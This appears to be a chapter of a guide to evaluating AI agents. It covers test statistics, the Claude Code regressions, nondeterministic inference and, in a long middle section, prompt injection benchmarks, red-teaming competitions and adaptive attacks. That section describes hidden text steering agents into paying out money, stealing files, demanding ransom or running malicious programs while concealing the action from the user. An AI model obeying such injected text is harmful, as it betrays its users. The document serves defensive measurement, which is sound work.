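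Stopping a test early is valid only with a method designed for it. A tester who keeps checking an ordinary 5% test and stops the first time it looks significant will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) builds on intervals that remain valid whenever the analyst stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) lists random case order as an assumption of its stopping method. If the attacks all come last in the question bank, a sequential test may pass a version before reaching any of them.

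### What developers test in practice

Most open-source agent projects have tests, but these mainly cover conventional code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. It found conventional tests in 87% and tests of security or safety boundaries in 61%. Half had an evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test of what the agent does. Only eight projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

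These figures count any project with at least one such test, even if that test checks very little. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thorough the tests are in ten large agents, focusing mainly on the parts of the scaffold that handle the model's output, for example by reading a tool call and deciding whether to carry it out. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code, with a range from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

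A test can run a line of code without checking that it works, so Xiong and colleagues planted small artificial faults in the same code. The tests detected 34% of them. Code that checks tool calls and permissions generally had better coverage than code that coordinates several agents. The team then built a tool that generates tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

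Conventional tests could probably catch many of these bugs, and they give the same verdict every time and don't need 540 runs. Neither study shows what companies do privately, and they may have evaluations that never appear in a public repository.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse for some users in March and April 2026, although Anthropic tests it in many ways. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's April post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the application. The developer interface to the models was unaffected, so a benchmark of the model alone would not have detected the problem.

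| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

In tests, the lower reasoning default gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged that a good trade, but users disagreed. More test cases would not have helped, because the company's mistake was giving too much weight to speed.

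The deletion of old reasoning was an ordinary software bug. Claude Code should have cleared the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn after that, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier edits. The change got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. Finding the cause took more than a week.

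A metamorphic test might have caught the bug. The tester would run the same coding task twice, once straight through and once with the clock moved forward more than an hour in the middle, then compare the next several turns. The test might still have missed the bug in some set-ups, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions.

The prompt line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and set a tighter limit on text between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression in the chosen evaluations. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it meant a fall from 90% to 87%, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,400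 unpaired cases per version. The breadth of the evaluations also mattered, since only one is reported to have shown the drop.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It will also gradually release changes that might make the agent less capable. A gradual release lets developers compare two groups of real users in the same week, if they assign users at random and change one thing at a time. In March and April, the three changes reached different users on different dates, and at first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

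## Prompt injection tests: measuring an application under attack

Prompt injection is a deliberate attack, unlike the unintended failures that release gates are meant to catch. An attacker writes text meant to replace an application's instructions, and may hide it in an email, web page or file that the application will read. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart.

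Suppose the refund assistant reads customers' order notes, and one note contains an instruction to pay out money. If the shop stops giving the assistant these notes, the attack never reaches the model. If the payment tool refunds no more than the price of the order, and only to the card used for the purchase, the attacker gains little even when the model follows the instruction. A filter or a member of staff may also stop the payment. The risk therefore depends on what the application reads, which tools it can use and what its safeguards catch, as well as on the model.

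Even the model's own resistance depends on where the attack arrives. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the same attack text placed either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, which the model reads beforehand. Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker 8.8% of the time when the text was in the returned data and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the more resistant model in one location was the less resistant in the other. That is not far from the 39 pairs we would expect if the two rankings were unrelated.

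Most of the models had no such hidden weakness. A test of tool data alone understated the higher of the two rates by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. But a shop that picks a model by its published rate still needs to know which part of the application that rate applies to. If the shop wrote all its own tools, outsiders can't edit the tool descriptions, so the rate for attacks through tool data is the relevant one.

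### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Sakib and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks and attacker goals. In the bank, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The attack text sits in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task.

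Each user task is paired with each attacker goal in the same setting. The workspace setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases. The four settings together had 629 cases at launch and now have more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The original 629 combine only 97 tasks and 27 goals, so they provide much less evidence than 629 independent tests would. Results vary widely across the cases. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, while one travel goal, which required two unrelated harmful actions, was never achieved.

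The benchmark reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack, with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that returns only empty responses, like the one that passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, would have an attack success rate of zero, but its low benign utility would show the problem. An agent that stops work whenever something looks suspicious is harder to spot, because it does well when there is no attack and resists every attack. Its utility under attack is low, since anyone who can get text in front of it can stop it working.

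Programs calculate all three scores from the state of the simulated accounts and the agent's output. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided LLM judges because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. To check for this, AgentDojo lets testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and see whether it can complete it.

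### The US government's re-test

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a re-test of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had done best on AgentDojo. With red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks for this model on a random part of the workspace tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks.

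The model was the same in both tests, so the increase came from the attackers' work. Because the team held tasks back for testing, the increase can't be explained by attacks that suited only the tasks the team had practised on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know an application in detail.

CAISI then looked at five attacker goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but that average covers goals that differ widely in the harm they cause. Another goal, running a malicious program, was serious and often achieved. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but one success would do much more harm than a stray email.

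The average also depends on which goals the testers include. If CAISI had added five more harmless goals with a success rate of 90%, the average would have risen to about 74% without the agent becoming any more dangerous. Reporting each goal separately avoids this problem and lets the owner of an application ignore goals that are impossible with its tools.

### From one attempt to many

Most benchmarks try each attack once, but attackers can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q. Over k independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success has the same formula as pass@k:

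1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 2%, the chance is 26% over 15 attempts and 87% over 100.

CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate for the five goals rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt in every case had independently had a 57% chance, the formula would give a figure indistinguishable from 100%. Evidently some cases gave way easily and others hardly ever. The formula holds for a single case with a fixed q, and putting an average q into it exaggerates the effect of repetition:

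| How an average of 2% is spread over cases | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every case | 2% | 26% | 87% |
| 10% in a fifth of cases, 0% in the rest | 2% | 16% | 20% |
| 100% in one case in 50, 0% in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

So the 87% is an upper bound as long as the attempts don't improve. Attempts often do improve, because an attacker who sees why one failed can write a better one, and the true figure may then be higher than the formula gives. The defender can lower it by blocking an account after several suspicious messages, or by allowing only one turn, as CheckMate does.

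An attacker can also repeat an attack across many victims by putting the same text on a web page that a thousand agents will read. If each agent has an independent 2% chance of obeying, about 20 will. If they all run the same model with the same settings, the outcomes may be much closer to all or nothing.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, pays members of the public to attack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

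To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Concealment matters because a user who reads only the reply would not know that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and an LLM judge graded the reply.

These percentages are successes divided by all attempts, including experiments by beginners and trial runs that participants never submitted for judging, so they don't measure the chance that a given attack works. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, looks worse when results are counted by scenario. Participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, or 35%, with about 12,000 attempts. Its 0.5% rate is therefore little reassurance to someone who runs an agent in one of those 13 scenarios. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

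The 35% is also well below what would be expected if attempts were independent. If the 12,000 attempts were spread evenly, each scenario would get about 324, and with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives an 80% chance of at least one success. Participants chose their own targets, so the effort was uneven, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

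Afterwards, Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who uses attacks collected from weak models may therefore learn almost nothing about a strong one. Some attacks also failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the model they had beaten, so even a proven attack needs more than one run.

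CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as a complement to benchmarks, especially for models that already resist the known attacks. The competition ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The largest round so far began in October. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. This round targets the scaffolds that companies ship, so its results should describe applications better than those of earlier rounds.

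Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If success rates fall from one round to the next, the models may therefore have become more robust, or the participants may have become less able to attack them. Re-testing a few old models in each round would help to distinguish between these explanations.

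### Attackers who adapt

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive attack". In the first, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. In the second, the attacker queries the application repeatedly, watches what it does and revises the attack after each failure. A determined attacker may do both.

As a general rule, fixed sets of attacks make an application look more robust than it is against someone who adapts.

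He and colleagues tested agents that they had trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of tasks (four of 40), depending on the model. Adaptation doesn't explain all of the difference, because the adaptive attackers also had far more attempts and harder conditions. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model.

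Adaptive tests are harder to compare because their results depend on the attacker. If one company's red team succeeds 5% of the time and another's 15%, the second company may have the weaker application or the better red team. A fixed set of attacks removes that ambiguity and is easy to repeat after every update, whereas an adaptive search can take hundreds of runs per task. It is therefore reasonable to use the fixed set as a regression test for known weaknesses and to base any claim about security on adaptive tests. A report of an adaptive test should give the attackers' time, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence, since finding no successful attacks in an afternoon is weaker evidence of security than finding none in a month.

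### Thousands of attacks that are nearly the same

Developers often use software to generate attacks, keep the successful ones and train the agent to resist them. A larger collection would presumably produce a more robust agent. He and colleagues compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

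The team then trained two models on each collection, using two methods, and tested the trained models with three new attacks. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful attack compromised.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
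| Llama-8B, copying good examples | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Two of those three differ by only one or two tasks, and for Llama-8B the collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where the gap is 20 percentage points. If the two results in that row are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true difference could plausibly be close to zero. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks produce a better defence, but it doesn't establish that they produce a worse one.

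The proposed explanation has some separate support. Once an attack program finds an approach that works, it is rewarded for repeating it. Both programs have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording, which are easy to produce without changing the approach. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies, and measured how well that list explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's list for Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. The team's own program, which gets an extra reward for a strategy not yet on the list, reached about 0.6. Language models did the describing and the grading, so the exact values deserve some caution.

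Near-duplicates distort a test set in the same way as they distort training. Suppose a set of 1,000 attacks contains 900 versions of one strategy and ten versions of each of ten others. If an application blocks the common strategy but is vulnerable to five of the rare ones, the attack success rate is 5%, even though the application fails against five of the 11 strategies, or 45%. If it is vulnerable only to the common strategy, the rate is 90%, although a single fix might remove the problem. In both cases, the 1,000 attacks provide about as much information as 11 attacks, one from each strategy.

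Removing identical texts from a set of attacks still leaves near-copies, because a changed comma makes a new text. Gray Swan's competition removed only exact copies. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues later found a group of 63, all written by one participant, that differed by little more than a few words. The group worked on nine models in 21 scenarios. Before relying on the size of a test set, a buyer could ask how many distinct strategies it contains and the success rate of each. Testers can also keep one or two whole strategies out of training and use them only for the final test.

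### One model with and without safeguards

AI developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. VentureBeat reported the figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which tested the same model with and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds around it. In one coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts even without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, the results were quite different:

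| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | not reported |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. The difference in attack success rate between the two environments without safeguards is much larger than the reduction from adding safeguards, so no single rate describes how secure Opus 4.6 is.

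The two percentages in the bottom row are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, of which attackers broke 11 without safeguards and eight with them. If so, the improvement is a difference of three scenarios. Even if the safeguards had no effect, three scenarios that changed by chance would all improve one time in eight. The result is encouraging but can't support a precise estimate of the safeguards' effect.

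Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and no one can sample attackers' future methods. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

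The 2.0% rate should not be compared directly with the earlier 17.8%, because the first allows 15 attempts and the second only one. The rate over 200 attempts also can't be calculated from the 2.0% alone. It would stay at 2% if all the successes came from a few very weak cases, but would rise to about 24% if every case were equally weak. A developer who publishes the rate at several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did in February, lets readers see which is closer to the truth.

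Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 also makes a with-and-without comparison, but for harmful requests from users. The model handled these requests better with the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt than through the developer interface without a system prompt. This supports testing the product separately from the model, as in the dispute over election answers, but it doesn't show that the same instructions stop injections, which come from a third party while the user's request is innocent.

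### When one success may be enough

Whether a low success rate is reassuring depends partly on how many texts an agent reads. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a small rate is a real risk. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 texts a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attack succeeds about once every 20 days, or 18 times a year. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

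The competition's rates may overstate the danger in practice, as Dziemian and colleagues say. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. But participants had only one turn, so the results leave out attacks that develop over a longer exchange.

A better reply to the pessimists is that an attack can do only what the application's permissions allow. If the refund assistant can refund at most the $140 order in front of it, 18 successes a year cost the shop about $2,500. If it can send any amount to any account, the first success might cost more than that, even though attacks succeed at the same rate. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing its choice of next action.

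AgentDojo provides some evidence that restricting an agent's permissions helps prevent attacks. In one defence, the agent chooses the tools it needs for the user's task before it reads any outside data, and can't use any others. An agent that has to summarise emails then has no way to send one. This defence cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. An attack detector also stopped many attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

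Restricting an agent's tools doesn't stop every attack. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that must pay a bill can pay the wrong person. The defence also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance because it learns what to do next only from what it reads. Some attacks, such as making the agent recommend a particular hotel, need no extra tool. Gray Swan's organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's legitimate task, so restricting tools would probably help less there than it did on AgentDojo.

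In those cases, permissions have to limit what each tool can do, as well as which tools the assistant can use. The shop can let the payment tool refund only the order under discussion, and require staff approval above $100. It can let the search tool return only the current customer's records, which also limits what the assistant could leak by accident. Attacks can still cause harm within those limits, such as a wrong refund of $40, and the success rate is again the measure to track for them.

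Security testers already work in roughly this order. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security organisation OWASP, covers models, applications and agents. It divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places where an attack could enter, exploitation, persistence, assessing the impact, reporting and repair. Testers assess the impact in a separate phase after an attack has succeeded, and an attack success rate does not measure it.

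Permissions are also easier to test than the model's resistance. A developer can assume the attack has worked, send the payment tool a command to refund $10,000, and check that the command is rejected. The test needs no attacker or language model, and if ordinary code enforces the limit, one run for each rule is usually enough.

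## Identical requests, different answers: variation from the serving system

Unlike a payment limit in ordinary code, a language model usually doesn't give the same result every time for the same input, even when its operator has turned off random sampling. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

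All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a person checking the birthplace would pass every reply. A test that compared each full reply with one stored reply would fail at least 92% of them, whichever one the tester had stored.

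### From a rounding error to a different reply

To choose a token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The choice then depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software draws at random, so a token with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. The Feynman experiment used temperature 0, so the replies could differ only if the scores did.

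The scores come from long sums, and the order of the additions affects the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. A small number can vanish when it is added to a huge one. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The order in which numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch on a graphics processor (GPU). When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can add up all of one request's numbers. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core adding them in that order rounds 1004 back to 1000 three times and ends with 1000. If two cores share the work, the first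 adds 1000 and 4 and rounds the result to 1000, the second adds 4 and 4 to get 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010.

A rounding difference usually changes nothing, because one token is far more probable than the others. When two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. Longer replies have more places where this can happen. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, about 10% of 100-token replies would change somewhere, compared with 63% of 1,000-token replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different final answer.

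The reply to a request depends on how many other customers are using the system, though not on what they write, because the server processes requests in batches and the batch size can change the results of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab found that multiplying a row of numbers on its own gave a different result from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048. A popular explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit every time.

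### What the repair costs

Batch-invariant inference removes this variation by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When the software has to split a sum, it fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary. For example, it always splits a sum of 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

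The repair slowed the server down. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. The first repaired version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the original. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the software, so the slowdown could probably be reduced. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built a deterministic mode on this work.

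Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same reply on another type of GPU or another version of the software. Another approach is to store numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, which reduces the variation by making each rounding error smaller. Some variation remains, and the model needs twice as much memory.

### Close calls in the probabilities

A tester who compares finished replies sees only the rounding differences that changed a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead. They ran ten exam questions on varied subjects 50 times each, alongside 1 to 15 other questions, on four open-weight models and four types of processor. They recorded how much each token's probability varied between runs, and stopped at the first point where any run diverged, because after that the model would have been continuing different texts.

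Most probabilities hardly moved. Those between roughly 10% and 90% moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 100% stayed almost still. The reason lies in how software converts scores to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the first has a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is its lead in score. If rounding raises d by 0.1, a token at 50% moves to 52.5%, while a token at 99% moves only to 99.1%. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts in both cases.

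Larger batches increased variation, but results were very similar across the four models and four processors. Fu and colleagues infer that if one model's benchmark score varies more than another's, it is likely because its answers are longer or involve more close calls. They tested only small models, each on a single processor, so a large model spread over many GPUs may behave differently.

Their results suggest that developers who can see token probabilities need only one run to find where the most likely tokens were nearly tied. A near-tie between "sorry" and "apologise" in the refund assistant's reply doesn't matter, but one between "approved" and "declined" is a good reason to run that request many more times.

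Fu and colleagues also expect rounding to have a real effect on text at temperatures above 0, but its effect on a pass rate is probably small. If a token's probability drifts between 48% and 52% with an average of 50%, a random draw still selects it half the time. The drift matters more to a developer who has fixed the random numbers to repeat a run exactly.

### Stable totals with changing items

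A score can stay almost constant across runs while the individual results change. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5 had to write three examples that satisfied each requirement and three that broke it, 258 in all. In three identical runs, 247, 251 and 246 of the examples were valid (95% to 97%).

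The number of valid cases was the same in every run for only 33 of the 43 requirements, and even for those 33 the test cases themselves may have differed. There were three syntax errors in the specification language in the first run, two in the second and six in the third. Other failures were the same in every run. For the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students do, and failed on all nine examples that should have broken the rule.

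Cunha and Macedo conclude that nondeterminism doesn't significantly affect GPT-5's overall effectiveness, and the totals support this conclusion. But a developer comparing two runs item by item could easily mistake ordinary variation for a regression. The experiment also can't show how much of the variation came from the server, because GPT-5 users can't set the temperature and the model may have been sampling at random.

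Coding agents vary in the same way. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study of five models in three scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the results of a median of 13% of tasks, or about six. Rerunning an unchanged set-up also changed 13%. So if six results change after a developer installs a new scaffold, that is no reason to think the scaffold caused any of the changes.

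The total score also varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run selected, and the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0. On 500 tasks, that is about the spread you would get if 225 tasks were coin tosses and the other 275 always had the same result. An improvement of two or three points, measured with one run of each version, may therefore be due entirely to chance.

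### Changes the tester cannot see

So far, the model and its software have stayed the same, but a tester who rents a model can't be sure of that. Several companies may host the same open-weight model with different types and numbers of processors and different batch sizes, all of which can alter the replies. A host might also run a cheaper copy that stores its numbers with fewer digits. This is a more serious problem than rounding in varying orders because it affects every request and may lower the quality of the replies.

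Fu and colleagues cite research on detecting such substitutions by comparing a provider's outputs over repeated requests. One mismatch proves little, because the same model can answer the same request differently, as the 80 versions of the Feynman reply show. An auditor needs many replies from both the provider and a trusted copy of the model, to check whether replies differ more between the two sets than within each set.

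A dated model name, such as the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 that Cunha and Macedo recorded, doesn't reflect every change to the system either. It would not have shown that Claude Code's default reasoning level had been lowered. Anthropic announced that change in a message inside the product, which an automated test would not read. Anthropic's own engineers found the bug that deleted old reasoning harder to reproduce because of an experiment with message queues that ran only on the company's internal servers.

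Anthropic had server trouble in August and early September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. The company later published a post-mortem that blamed three separate faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into replies, and the third made the system select poor responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. On 12 September, it announced in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, more than a month after the decline began.

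In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Even a fault of that size is hard to detect with an ordinary evaluation. If the wrong server cut the success rate on affected requests from 90% to 60%, the overall success rate for that hour would have fallen by just under 5 points. To have a good chance of detecting that drop, a test would need more than 500 cases before the fault and at least as many during that hour. Reading individual bad replies might have been quicker, because stray foreign characters in an English answer are easy to spot.

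The risk also depended on where a customer bought access. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, puts the peak share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two testers who used "Claude Sonnet 4" that August could have had very different chances of being misrouted without knowing it.

The same summary quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers the quality of a model because of demand, the time of day or server load. This is compatible with the batch effect, because the rounding errors that may change a reply's wording when the server is busy have no particular tendency to make the answer worse.

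### Memory, processors and time limits

In a coding test, an agent also depends on the container where it installs software, runs programs and edits files. A container is an isolated environment with set amounts of memory and processor power. If a program exceeds the memory limit, the container may crash, and the task then fails even if the agent's plan was good.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that resource settings alone can shift scores by more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic began investigating when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. About 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors unrelated to the model, according to a summary by ZenML. Anthropic then tried six resource settings, and the most generous scored 6 points higher than the strictest.

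For comparison, the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth on the leaderboard all scored between 62% and 67%, according to the LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*. Six more points would have moved an agent past all of them. The post also found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were small enough to be noise, even without accounting for differences in equipment.

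Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, so the scores became steadier without the tasks becoming easier. Beyond that, the test became easier, and agents solved tasks that they had failed before. A company should test its agents with the resources they will have in use, because a score earned with unlimited memory doesn't show how well an agent will work on a small rented server.

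Server load can also affect scores through time limits. When many customers are using a model, its replies can arrive more slowly, so the agent completes fewer steps before its time runs out. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Its maintainers set memory and processor limits by Anthropic's method, and they now treat any change in resources as a reason to rerun every trial. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) described an earlier release that had revised 28 tasks. The largest gains came on tasks where outdated dependencies, unsuitable resources or unclear instructions had made agents fail.

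The test harness can change agents' scores even after the agents have finished. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks that touch the database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, and the software recorded those runs as failures. Grading those runs by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap without new runs. In another case, a newer grader misread four files of saved runs and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error message. Liu suggests publishing the share of runs that the grader scored.

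### Whether to remove the variation

The strongest reason to remove this variation is to make debugging easier. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly refunds a whole order once in 200 attempts. Without an exact repeat, the developer may have to run the request hundreds of times to see the fault again, and even more to be confident that a fix worked. With batch-invariant inference and a fixed temperature of 0, the failing request fails every time, so the developer can change one line and see the effect. Comparisons between versions also need fewer cases, because neither version fails at random. Two servers with the same hardware and software should then give identical replies, so any mismatch is a sign of a fault, and a company could check for mismatches continuously without grading the answers.

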